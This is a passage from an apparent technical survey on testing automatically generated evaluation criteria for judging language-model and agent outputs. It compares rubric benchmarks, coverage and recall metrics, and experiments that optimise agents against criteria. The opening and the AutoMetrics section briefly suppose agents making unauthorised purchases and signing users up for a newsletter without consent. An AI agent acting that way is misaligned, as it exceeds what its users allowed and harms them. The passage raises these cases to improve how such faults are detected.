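Weighting can't help with a severe problem that never occurs in the sample. If an agent makes an unauthorised purchase in one run out of 200, a sample of 100 runs has only a 39% chance of including one, so even commenters who would always notice such a purchase will probably never see it. A team should write criteria for such events by hand and test the judge on staged runs in which they happen. It should also leave these criteria out of the redundancy calculation, because the search would tend to remove them when the events are rare.

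## Matching against expert rubrics and peer reviews

Experts who write criteria for rare events can also list everything a good answer needs, and a team can then test automatically derived criteria against that list instead of against comments. In several benchmarks, people with domain knowledge write a rubric for each task, a language model writes its own from the same task, and a matcher compares the two.

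A comment covers only what one person noticed, but a rubric is meant to be complete, so a generated criterion that matches nothing in the rubric is more suspicious than a trait that matches no comment. A team can also run this comparison before its agent has produced any output. Because no judge is involved, a miss means that the list lacks a criterion, provided the matcher is right, whereas a miss in AutoLibra's coverage can also come from a judge's mistaken verdict. But a list can match the experts' perfectly and still contain criteria that no judge applies well.

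### How RubricBench compares two lists

For RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of responses, each with the instruction, a label for the response people preferred, and a human-written rubric. They kept only pairs that are hard to judge, for instance because the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long or sounds more confident. Two annotators each wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria. Each criterion is specific to one task (for example, a walking tour for elderly people should include rest breaks), whereas AutoLibra's criteria have to apply to many runs.

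Suppose the human rubric has M criteria, and H of them match at least one generated criterion. The generated list has K criteria, and U of those match no human criterion. Then

recall = H / M,

hallucination rate = U / K,

structural F1 = 2 · recall · precision / (recall + precision),

where precision is 1 minus the hallucination rate.

| | Against comments | Against a human rubric |
|---|---|---|
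| Share of the yardstick that the list captures | Coverage | Recall |
| Share of the list's output with no counterpart | Redundancy | Hallucination rate |
| What the matcher compares | Aspects and the judge's verdicts | Two lists of criteria |
| Single combined score | None | Structural F1 |

For example, suppose a model writes 13 criteria for a task whose human rubric has five. Three of the 13 match a human criterion, but two of those match the same one, so recall is 2/5, or 40%. The hallucination rate is 10/13, or 77%, and structural F1 is 29%.

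"Hallucination" is a misleading name for generated criteria that match no human one. Zhang and colleagues asked for essential conditions, not an exhaustive checklist, and the senior reviewer removed anything the two annotators didn't agree on. A list of 15 sensible criteria that included all five human ones would still have a hallucination rate of 67%. In a separate analysis, a language model rated how necessary each criterion was to the instruction. It gave 17.9% of generated criteria and 10.1% of human ones the lowest rating, which was for irrelevant or invented requirements. So most generated criteria without a match are probably relevant.

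Recall is easier to interpret, and it was low for all five methods that Zhang and colleagues tested.

| Method | Criteria per task | Recall | Hallucination rate | Structural F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% | 38.3% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% | 24.8% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% | 28.3% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 38.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% | 31.5% |

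Two criteria match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. This strict rule lowers recall and F1 and raises the hallucination rate. The matcher agreed with people on only 79% of a sample of 200 criteria, so small differences between methods mean little.

RocketEval and CheckEval have almost the same F1, although CheckEval finds half as many human criteria again. AutoLibra's selection rule, which puts coverage first, would choose CheckEval without hesitation. This seems the better rule when the yardstick leaves out sensible criteria, as both comments and RubricBench's rubrics do. (CheckEval had some help. It starts from broad criteria that people selected.)

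### What the missing criteria cost

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the missing criteria matter by having language models pick the better response in each pair, first with criteria the models had written and then with the human criteria. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the response people preferred 57.8% of the time with its own criteria and 84.9% with the human criteria. Across seven models, the gap between the two rates ranged from 22 to 28 points.

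In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice that the rate is missing, avoid guessing, and ask for it. The generated criteria check whether the arithmetic is valid. A judge prefers the response that asks for the rate when using the human rubric, but the one that assumes 3% when using the generated criteria.

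Like the models, human evaluators did worse with generated criteria. On 100 of the pairs, they were right 92% of the time with the human criteria and 61% of the time with generated ones. Length doesn't explain the human rubrics' advantage, since Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with the full list it had written itself.

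The size of the gap partly reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. One of their filters kept pairs on which model judges had reasoned badly, and they looked for pairs where length or formatting points to the wrong response. On ordinary pairs, a judge with mediocre criteria would be right more often.

### Learning from earlier rubrics

Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, built a system called RubricDuo on the idea that examples of how experts judged other tasks should help a model predict what they want. They gave it 917 of RubricBench's human rubrics and held out 230 for the test, much as AutoLibra holds out comments.

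RubricDuo gives the example of a request for a two-night hotel stay within $300 in total, including taxes and fees. A rubric for a similar hotel request might limit the nightly rate but omit the fees. A rubric for a restaurant booking is more useful here because it requires the total to include a service charge. RubricDuo therefore groups past criteria by underlying requirement, such as staying within a budget, as well as by topic. It drafts a list of criteria using similar tasks and relevant requirements, then revises each one using past criteria that share its requirement.

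On the held-out tasks, precision was 43.83%, recall 45.97% and F1 43.64%, the highest of the automatic methods. The table also shows accuracy, the share of pairs in which a judge using the criteria picks the response people preferred. CaRG, a rival method, writes criteria from a pool of evaluation dimensions it builds from past tasks.

| Method and generator | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
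|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task alone, Qwen3.7-flash | 41.20% | 39.97% | 39.08% | 47.08% |
| CaRG, Qwen3.7-flash | 37.71% | 36.15% | 35.48% | 50.88% |
| RubricDuo, Qwen3.7-flash | 43.83% | 45.97% | 43.64% | 53.34% |
| Task alone, Qwen3.8-flash | 28.65% | 53.27% | 35.80% | 54.88% |
| RubricDuo, Qwen3.8-flash | 37.83% | 56.73% | 41.85% | 55.85% |

With human rubrics, the same judge reached 75.11%. CaRG's criteria agree less with the human rubrics than criteria written from the task alone do, but they lead to better judgments. Deng and colleagues conclude that closer agreement with human rubrics doesn't necessarily improve judgments, because criteria outside the human list can also help tell good responses from bad ones. CaRG's lead is only about nine of the 230 pairs, which is weak evidence on its own.

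For criteria written from the task alone, switching to Qwen3.8-flash lowered F1 by three points but raised accuracy by almost eight, probably because the newer model writes longer lists. If each matching generated criterion corresponds to a different human one, then K × precision = M × recall, where K and M are the numbers of generated and human criteria. The generated list is therefore recall/precision times as long as the human one. That ratio is 0.97 for the older generator and 1.86 for the newer one. F1 penalises the additional criteria, but they evidently did not make the judge less accurate.

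Expert rubrics also reflect the experts who wrote them. Deng and colleagues repeated the test on HealthBench. They used Dhole's method, which shows the generator rubrics for similar questions, and compared it with giving no examples. Recall was 26.7% with rubrics from HealthBench, 15.1% with rubrics from RubricBench, and about 15% with no examples. Some of the gain must come from medical knowledge, but some may come from the physicians' habits in writing criteria. A random split can't separate the two, because the same group of physicians wrote the rubrics on both sides of the split, as with AutoLibra's annotators.

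### When the expected value has to match

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the share of expert criteria for which some generated criterion requires the same thing and specifies the same expected value. The value has to match because a finance criterion can address the right point and still be useless for grading. Suppose an expert's criterion says that an answer should put a company's net debt at $2.1 billion. If the generated criterion says only that the answer should state the net debt, an answer with the wrong figure would satisfy it.

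AutoLibra similarly requires signs to agree. Under both requirements, the matcher rejects pairs that concern the same thing but would lead to different verdicts. The value requirement is much harder to meet by chance, because a sign has only two possibilities and a sum of money has many.

In FinAutoRubric, one model researches every expected value in sources published before a fixed date, and a model from another family checks the value. Lee and colleagues compared the system's rubrics with those of three finance benchmarks. Each cell shows coverage with the value requirement, then without it.

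| Method | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qworld | 24.1% / 91.8% | 17.1% / 68.1% | 16.9% / 93.9% |
| EvalAgent | 24.2% / 89.9% | 21.5% / 62.6% | 19.3% / 95.3% |
| FinAutoRubric | 60.8% / 77.7% | 40.7% / 44.6% | 80.8% / 93.5% |

Qworld has high coverage when values are ignored, which Lee and colleagues attribute to enumeration. It expands each question into many scenarios and perspectives, which produces criteria on nearly everything an expert might mention. But when the researchers ranked eight answers to each question by their scores, Qworld's rankings agreed least with the experts' on all three benchmarks. The comparison favours FinAutoRubric in one respect, since most of the rival methods don't research values at all, but that is also why wrong answers pass their criteria.

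This study also tested whether the expert rubrics are a sound standard for comparison. Three analysts compared the expert and generated rubrics for 45 questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated one in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert one in 21, with seven ties. The analysts work in-house for the system's developers, so they may share the developers' idea of a good rubric. But the expert rubrics for three of the 45 questions contained mistakes. One applied changes in general and administrative expenses to a restaurant chain's restaurant-level profit, a measure that excludes them. A generated criterion that is correct on this point loses coverage because it doesn't match the expert rubric.

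Expert rubrics can also be too long. FrontierFinance's rubrics contain many facts that the question doesn't ask for. FinAutoRubric's coverage was lowest on FrontierFinance, yet the analysts preferred FinAutoRubric's rubrics in 42 of 45 judgments. When a generated list scores low against an expert list, it is worth reading the unmatched criteria before concluding that the generated list is at fault.

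### Fifty-four criteria for one paper

As a standard for comparison, peer reviews fall between comments and rubrics. Experts write them, but each review is about one paper, and no reviewer mentions everything. In *RubricReviewer*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to split reviews of ICLR submissions into single judgments and infer the criterion behind each. For instance, a remark that every component had appeared in earlier work becomes a question about whether the method is new enough. They then measured how many of these criteria their system would produce for 200 papers.

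The system wrote an average of 53.8 criteria per paper and reached a recall of 80.5%. The other systems wrote between 7.7 and 13.5 criteria, and the best of them had a recall of 45.7%. Guo and colleagues don't report precision. They argue that reviewers legitimately leave out many concerns, so a system shouldn't lose points for raising them. This is also the argument against taking redundancy at face value. But without a penalty for extra criteria, a system can raise its recall by writing more of them.

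Length alone could account for the whole gain. Suppose each criterion in the best rival's list has the same independent chance of matching any given human criterion. A recall of 45.7% with 13.3 criteria implies a chance of 4.5% per criterion, and 53.8 criteria of the same quality would then reach

1 − (1 − 0.457)^(53.8/13.3) = 91.5%.

That estimate is too optimistic, because a system asked for four times as many criteria would repeat itself and run out of good ones. Still, RubricReviewer's 80.5% is below what the rival would achieve without those problems, so we can't conclude from the reported figures that RubricReviewer's criteria are better chosen.

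Forty of the criteria on each list are the same for every paper. Guo and colleagues derived them from earlier ICLR reviews, and they include questions about whether the contribution is new, whether the experiments support the claims, and whether the paper is clearly written. When Guo and colleagues removed these 40, recall fell from 80.5% to 25.1%. Since the remaining criteria, about 14 per paper, cover only 25.1% of the reviewers' criteria, the fixed 40 must cover at least 55.4% (80.5 − 25.1) by themselves. That is higher than the recall of every rival system, even though those systems read the paper and the fixed criteria aren't adapted to it.

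The 14 criteria written for each paper aren't necessarily poor. Guo and colleagues trained the model to leave out anything on the fixed list, so it couldn't name the most common concerns. Producing a good fixed list is also an achievement, and it is what AutoLibra aims to do. But "is the paper clearly written?" could apply to almost any paper, so matching it is little evidence that the system noticed what was unclear.

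The same study provides a figure that does depend on the verdict. For each human criterion, Guo and colleagues checked whether the system's overall verdict agreed with the reviewers', which makes this measure the closest counterpart to AutoLibra's coverage. RubricReviewer scored 61.4%, and the best rival, AgentReview, scored 35.3%. Dividing by recall separates the list from the judging. RubricReviewer's verdict agreed on 61.4/80.5, or 76%, of the criteria it had found, and AgentReview's on 35.3/45.2, or 78%. The entire lead comes from having more of the reviewers' criteria on the list, not from judging them more accurately. (The additional criteria may be harder to judge, which would make 76% more impressive than it looks.)

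### A fixed budget of criteria

Comparing the same number of criteria from every method removes the effect of list length. Each system ranks its criteria by importance, and the researcher calculates recall from the first 5, 10, 20 and 40. RubricReviewer's criteria are better chosen if its recall is higher than the other methods' at every length, but if recall is the same, it has only written more criteria.

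The ranking matters because cutting lists at random would be unfair to long ones. If each human criterion that RubricReviewer recalls has a single match among its 53.8 criteria, a random 12 of them would have an expected recall of only 18%. The list of 40 general criteria can easily be cut by frequency instead, since Guo and colleagues publish how often reviewers raised each one. They divide the criteria into three groups: ideas and methods, experiments, and presentation. The four most common criteria in each group account for 68%, 57% and 86% of that group's review excerpts, respectively. Those 12 criteria would make a strong baseline for any system presented as tailoring its criteria to the paper.

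A researcher could also run the test in the other direction by adding the same 40 criteria to AgentReview's list of about 13, making it as long as RubricReviewer's. AgentReview's recall would rise to at least 55.4%, and any remaining difference between the two systems would come from their paper-specific criteria.

Longer lists of criteria aren't necessarily worse. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, argue for the fewest criteria that do the job, because each one costs money to apply and adds some noise from the judge. Their system first added criteria, going from 20.6 to 31.0 per task, and the rank correlation between its scores and those from expert rubrics rose from 0.364 to 0.395. It then removed criteria that weak or evasive answers could satisfy, or that a weaker model's answers passed more often than a stronger model's. That left 26.7 per task and raised the correlation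 to 0.408. These correlations measure agreement between scores, not recall, but they suggest that a team should write many criteria and then remove the poor ones. Near-duplicates are obvious candidates for removal. Dhole measures the share of pairs of generated criteria that are overly similar and calls it redundancy, which is unrelated to AutoLibra's measure of the same name.

Packing several requirements into one criterion gets around a budget that counts only criteria. Some of RubricReviewer's general criteria already do this. One covers the method, the experimental setup, the hyperparameters and the implementation details, and would match a complaint about any of the four. Before applying the budget, a researcher should split such criteria into single requirements, which RubricBench's annotators had to write from the start, or limit the total number of words instead.

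## Does high coverage make the criteria useful?

A list of criteria can cover nearly everything people comment on and still be poor at telling good work from bad. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial AI scribe, which drafts the clinical note after a medical appointment. Clinicians can comment on a draft and rate it from one to five stars. They compared a checklist derived from those comments with one that a model wrote without seeing any. Both covered about 98% of the comments, but the one derived from comments did better on every other test.

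### Two checklists with almost the same coverage

The roughly 7,700 comments concern the part of the note that contains the diagnoses and treatment plan. GPT-4o read them in eight batches and wrote 97 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plan avoids duplicate statements. Merging near-duplicates and dropping questions that don't apply to every appointment left 50.

The team then checked whether a judge could apply each question. They took ten notes that passed it, had a model rewrite the notes so that they should fail, and dropped the question if the judge caught fewer than 70% of the rewrites. This removed ten questions, including one about speculative language. From the other 40 they chose the set with the highest value of

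αC + (1 − α)D − λk,

where C is coverage, D measures how little the questions overlap in the comments they cover, and k is the number of questions. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.0005, the best set had 25 questions. The checklist written without comments had ten.

| | From comments (25 questions) | Without comments (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Diversity (D) | 0.917 | 0.897 |
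| Predicting ratings: accuracy | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Predicting ratings: macro F1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Drop in score on damaged notes | 2.30 | 0.91 |

By the team's own formula, the two checklists are nearly equal, at 0.94 and 0.93.

To measure coverage, Zhou and colleagues gave a language model the checklist and one comment at a time, and asked which questions covered the comment. The model did not see the note, and no judge had applied the questions to it. A complaint about a missing medication change therefore counts as covered if the checklist has a question about medication changes, even if a judge would have answered "yes" to that question for the same note. AutoLibra's rule is stricter because a complaint can match only questions that the note failed. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a note passes 7 of 10 questions. A complaint about that note could match any of the ten under their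 method, but only the three failed questions under AutoLibra's.

Coverage scores quickly approach 100% because a single matching question is enough to cover a comment, and the questions are broad (for example, whether the section gives a detailed plan for each problem). If every question had an independent one-in-three chance of fitting a given comment, ten questions would cover 98% of comments and 25 would cover practically all of them. A list that starts at 97.8% can gain at most 2.2 points, however much its questions improve.

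Zhou and colleagues don't report setting any comments aside for the coverage test, and they chose the 25 questions partly for their coverage. But holding comments back would not have solved the problem. The ten-question checklist was made without using any of the comments and still covered 97.8% of them. A held-out test could only have lowered the 25-question checklist's coverage of 98.8%, and its one-point lead might have disappeared.

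The prediction test separates the checklists better, though it doesn't involve any notes either. A logistic regression classifier predicted whether a comment came with one star or five, using only which questions the comment matched. There were 1,113 one-star comments and 680 five-star ones, so always guessing one star gives an accuracy of 0.62, the same as the ten-question checklist. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two ratings, which penalises a classifier for ignoring the rarer one. Always guessing one star would score 0.38, and the ten-question checklist scored 0.43. So matches to its questions give almost no information about whether a clinician was satisfied. Matches to the longer checklist give some, but its accuracy of 0.70 shows only that satisfied and dissatisfied clinicians write about somewhat different topics, not that a judge reading the notes could predict the ratings.

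A judge did read notes in the damage test. The team took 207 notes from ACI-bench, a public collection, and deleted, repeated or shuffled sentences, or inserted irrelevant ones. The reported drops, 2.30 for the 25-question checklist and 0.91 for the 10-question one, are hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues define them as averages over yes-or-no questions, which can't exceed 1, so the figures must be on another scale. If they count the questions whose answer changed to "no", about 9% of the answers changed on each checklist. If they are percentage points, the longer checklist was two and a half times as sensitive.

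Scores from the longer checklist fell significantly for every kind of damage. Scores from the shorter one did not fall significantly when the team repeated sentences or shuffled them within a section. This is likely because the longer checklist has several questions about redundancy and organisation, while the closest question in the shorter one asks about a "clear and concise diagnosis". With coverage at 97.8%, the matcher probably matched that question to many complaints about repetition and counted them as covered, even though the checklist could not reliably detect repetition in a note.

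The team also tested the checklists on 109 pairs of drafts for which experts agreed on the better one. The better draft scored significantly higher on the longer checklist but not on the shorter one. This is weaker evidence for the longer checklist than it seems, because the difference between the two results could still be due to chance.

### Weighting criteria by how well they predict ratings

A team that has human ratings can also use them to choose the criteria. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose 17 measures for a task, most of them single criteria or short scoring guides for a judge. It adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing measures, keeps the 30 that seem most relevant, and scores a set of outputs with each. A regression against those ratings then picks five measures and weights them.

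They use a method called partial least squares, which works even when there are more measures than ratings. It looks for the weights w that maximise

cov(Xw, y)², with ‖w‖ = 1,

where X contains the standardised scores, one column per measure, and y contains the ratings. With a single component, as here, the solution is simple: each measure's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. As a last step, the system removes any generated measure with a negative weight, because the model wrote all of them to reward good work.

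Ryan and colleagues tested the result with Kendall's τ, the share of output pairs that the scores and ratings rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The table compares AutoMetrics with the best alternative on each task, for two judge models.

| Task | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B | Best alternative | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.272 |
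| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.324 | 0.327 |
| Product descriptions (EvalGen) | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.334 | 0.193 |
| Accepting code edits | 0.145 | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.152 |
| Travel planning (CoGym) | 0.365 | 0.353 | −0.034 | 0.223 |

AutoMetrics is usually ahead, but most of its leads are small, and none of the predictions closely matches the human ratings. A τ of 0.365 means the scores put about 68% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for guessing. The result for travel planning depends entirely on the judge model. Only 37 ratings were available to fit the weights for that task, whereas Ryan and colleagues found on larger data sets that performance levels off at around 80 ratings. They also warn that criteria developed with one model work less well with another. In a separate test, the scores fell for 81% to 98% of deliberately worsened outputs, depending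 on the task, so the criteria are better for detecting damage than for ranking ordinary work.

The weights are something coverage cannot provide. Without anyone assigning severities by hand, the regression estimates from the ratings how much each criterion matters.

But AutoMetrics can discard a criterion that people clearly want. In the five shopping runs from the start, four people complained about the newsletter. If the list had a criterion about consent and the judge scored it correctly, Run A would get +1 and the other four would get −1. But Run A also had the lowest rating, because the agent did so badly at the task, so the correlation between consent and the ratings would be −0.62 and the last step would remove the criterion. Ordinary regression would avoid this mistake by adjusting for how well the agent did the task, but it needs more ratings than measures. And if the agent had signed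 up all five people, the consent scores would never vary, so no regression could give them a weight.

What people rated also matters. For travel planning, Ryan and colleagues used ratings of the finished plan, and their illustration of the method for this task includes criteria about local culture, accommodation and specific detail. None of the five measures concerns how quickly the agent responded, although slowness was the most common fault in AutoLibra's analysis of the same study (which also included other tasks). An agent can freeze and still produce a good itinerary, so the comments reveal the freezing but ratings of the itinerary won't. Another of the five measures is a general-purpose reward model, a network trained to predict human preferences. It may improve the correlation, but a developer can't tell from its score what to fix.

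Ryan and colleagues call correlation with ratings "criterion validity" and distinguish it from "content validity", which is whether a measure represents what it is supposed to. They consider content validity hard to quantify directly and publish the judge's reasoning for people to inspect. Coverage partly addresses this difficulty by measuring how much of the content of people's comments the criteria capture.

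### Passing a run that failed

When a program can verify the outcome of a run, a team can also check whether the judge's mistakes are mostly passing failed runs or failing successful ones. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, repeatedly revised a rubric to improve a judge's agreement with known outcomes. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the judge did not agree with the outcomes significantly more often with the final rubric than with a generic one. It passed fewer failed runs with the final rubric, six out of 52 (11.5%) compared with nine (17.3%), but a difference of three runs could easily be luck.

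Distinguishing false passes from false fails is still useful, since a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail usually leads only to a retry. Coverage doesn't reflect this distinction, because a complaint that the judge contradicted with a +1 counts the same as one that no criterion fits. A team could rerun the matcher on the unmatched complaints, this time against the positive traits, and report the contradictions separately. If 5 of 30 complaints have no match and the judge praised the behaviour in 3 of those 5, adding criteria would be the wrong fix.

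### Editing an answer and scoring it twice

Correlation shows whether two sets of scores agree on existing outputs, but someone using criteria to improve a system needs to know what happens when the outputs change. Skalnes and colleagues test this by editing an answer to satisfy one rubric and then scoring it with another, a method they call interventional transfer.

Suppose the second rubric has m criteria, of which the answer passes p before the edit and p′ after it. If the edit was meant to make the answer pass the first rubric, the transfer is

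Q⁺ = (p′ − p) / (m − p),

which is the net gain as a share of the criteria that the answer had failed. If the edit was meant to make it fail the first rubric, the transfer is

Q⁻ = (p − p′) / p,

which is the net loss as a share of the criteria that it had passed. For example, an answer passes 6 of 10 expert criteria. A model edits it to pass every generated criterion, and it now passes 7 expert criteria, so Q⁺ is 1/4, or 25%. Another edit makes the original answer fail every generated criterion and leaves it passing only 2 expert ones, so Q⁻ is 4/6, or 67%. Skalnes and colleagues add up the gains or losses over all questions before dividing.

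They applied this to the 105 HealthBench questions they had used to compare the wording of generated and physician criteria. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the answers and then edited them, with instructions to change as little as possible. A different model judged them.

| The edit makes the answer | Scored with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fail every generated criterion | Expert rubric | Loses 55–70% of the criteria it had passed |
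| Fail every expert criterion | Generated rubric | Loses 40–65% |
| Pass every generated criterion | Expert rubric | Significant gain only for Opus-5's rubrics, 11% |
| Pass every expert criterion | Generated rubric | Significant gain only for Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |

The generated rubrics could be used to flag answers that have become much worse, because an answer that gets much worse by one rubric usually gets worse by the other. But they are poor targets for improving answers. Even with Opus-5's rubrics, an answer that met every generated criterion still lacked about nine-tenths of what the physicians had found missing. Comparing the wording of the criteria had not revealed this, and the results of that comparison depend heavily on how a match is defined.

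The asymmetry may arise partly because answers are easier to ruin than to improve. Edits meant to fail every generated criterion cut the answers to 42% of their original length on average, and deleting a paragraph also removes other good points in it. Shortening answers to the same length without targeting any criterion would show how much of the loss comes from deletion alone.

Length can't be the whole explanation, though. Skalnes and colleagues also edited answers for one criterion at a time, and the edits meant to make an answer fail the criterion shortened answers by only 8%. For generated criteria, 47% to 57% of these edits left the expert rubric's results unchanged. The share rose to 82% to 87% when the edit was meant to satisfy a criterion that the answer had failed. Even without being told, a capable model probably covers the points that everybody would list, and the points it misses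 are probably the ones on which rubrics differ most.

If criteria derived from comments behave in the same way, a list with high coverage could work well for detecting that an agent has deteriorated but still be a weak guide to improving it. To test this, a team would have to change the agent and run it again. Editing a trajectory wouldn't work, because a different click would have led to a different page and changed everything after it.

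### Criteria as targets for improving an agent

Zhu and colleagues did this with Baba-Is-AI, the puzzle game about pushing word blocks. In the ICLR version of their experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the game, derives the criteria and rewrites the agent's prompt. Before each of three stages, people comment on 18 runs, three for each of six tasks. From these comments, the model derived five criteria for the first stage, five more for the second and one for the third. Within a stage, the agent plays the six tasks, the judge scores the runs, and the model revises the prompt to raise the scores. The model isn't told to raise the success rate.

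Success across all 40 tasks still rose by about 20%. The agent first learned to account for the edge of the map when forming rules, then to form winning conditions consistently, and later to change rules about the character it controls. Since 34 of the tasks were not used in the process, it must have learned something general about the game.

Success dipped in the third stage, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the agent overthinking. Their plots of the criterion scores can't show a similar dip clearly, because one is a running maximum, which never falls, and the other is a cumulative average, which changes slowly. The dip suggests that a list of criteria can stop being a good target even if it covered the comments it came from. That is a reason to score the list on comments about the new runs before continuing to optimise.

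The 2025 version had different experiments. Two of the paper's authors revised a GPT-4o agent's prompts by hand to improve its scores on the criteria, ignoring task success. For web browsing, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on the 10% of runs with the highest total scores.

| | Average criterion score | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Baba-Is-AI, prompts revised by people | 15.8% → 56.7% | 33.3% → 52.7% |
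| MiniHack, prompts revised by people | – | 10% → 25% |
| WebVoyager, fine-tuning | 45.9% → 69.9% | 34.8% → 39.7% |

The revised Baba-Is-AI prompts also raised the success rate of another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 38% to 58% on the held-out tasks. On WebVoyager, selecting training runs with a judge that assessed only whether the agent had reached its goal produced no significant improvement. This comparison favours behaviour criteria over judging success alone, at least for choosing training data. But the agent's success rate rose by only 5 points, while its criterion scores rose by 24.

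### Why this is only indirect evidence for coverage

These experiments show that derived criteria can guide improvement, but not that high coverage is the reason. Every agent worked towards a list that Zhu and colleagues had chosen for its high coverage, so there was no low-coverage list for comparison.

In the GPT-4o experiment on Baba-Is-AI, as coverage rose, the success rate across all 40 tasks rose from 30% to 40%, 43% and then 55%. The correlation is 0.94, but any two quantities that rise over four rounds will correlate strongly. In MiniHack, coverage rose by only five points, yet success more than doubled.

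The other steps in each round could also explain much of the gain. Somebody watched 18 runs and described what went wrong, and a person or a model then rewrote the prompt with access to the runs. These steps might have worked just as well without any criteria. The gain also didn't require the agent to improve on every criterion. By the last round of the GPT-4o experiment, the score for recognising a winning condition had risen from 35% to 87.5%, but the score for constructing a winning rule was still 5.3%.

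*AutoMetrics* reports a better-controlled experiment of this kind. Ryan and colleagues derived three criteria from the outcomes of simulated airline-service runs and used them to optimise an agent's prompt. The agent's success rate on 25 test tasks rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the same optimiser used the true outcomes. The criteria were about as good a target as success itself. But the system learned them from success labels, so this result is not evidence that criteria that cover human comments are useful.

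A direct test would derive two lists of the same length from the same comments, one with a held-out coverage of, say, 85% and the other 60%. The same optimiser would improve one agent against each list for the same number of rounds, and a third agent would get only the raw comments. Coverage matters if the agent optimised for the 85% list does best, but if the third agent does equally well, the criteria added nothing to the comments. Each version needs about 380 runs, or roughly ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% success. The researcher should also repeat the whole optimisation several times because its outcome varies. In the airline experiment, the margin of error on the 68% result was 11 points even after five trials.

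CoGym allows a test that requires less work, because its users both commented and gave ratings. AutoLibra's search already generates at least 20 lists with different coverage. A researcher could check whether verdicts from the lists with higher coverage better predict the ratings on held-out runs. It would be fairest to compare lists of the same length, since longer ones tend to have higher coverage.

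### What each test detects and misses

No single test measures everything a team wants to know, and several need data the team may not have. The table compares the coverage test with the alternatives.

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of held-out comments, with verdicts (AutoLibra) | Comments on new runs | Remarks with no matching criterion or with a wrong verdict | Problems nobody mentions; how much each remark matters |
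| Coverage without verdicts (Zhou and colleagues) | Comments only | Topics that no question addresses | Wrong verdicts; differences between lists once scores are near 100% |
| Redundancy | Comments on new runs | Verdicts that no comment confirms | Whether those verdicts are wrong or people just didn't mention the point |
| Match with an expert rubric | A rubric for each task | Requirements that the list lacks | Judge errors; mistakes and omissions in the rubric |
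| Predicting ratings (AutoMetrics) | About 80 rated outputs | Which criteria go with high and low ratings | Faults that occur in every run or barely affect the rating |
| Deliberately damaged outputs | Good outputs and a way to spoil them | Criteria whose verdicts don't respond to a known fault | Faults nobody thought to introduce |
| Known outcomes (Quinn and colleagues) | A program that verifies success | Failed runs that the judge passes | Bad behaviour in runs that succeed |
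| Interventional transfer (Skalnes and colleagues) | A second rubric and outputs that a model can edit | Whether a gain or loss on one list carries over to the other | Anything absent from both lists; side effects of the edits |
| Improving an agent with the criteria | Repeated runs and a separate measure of success | Whether working towards the list helps | Which criteria helped, and whether coverage was the reason |
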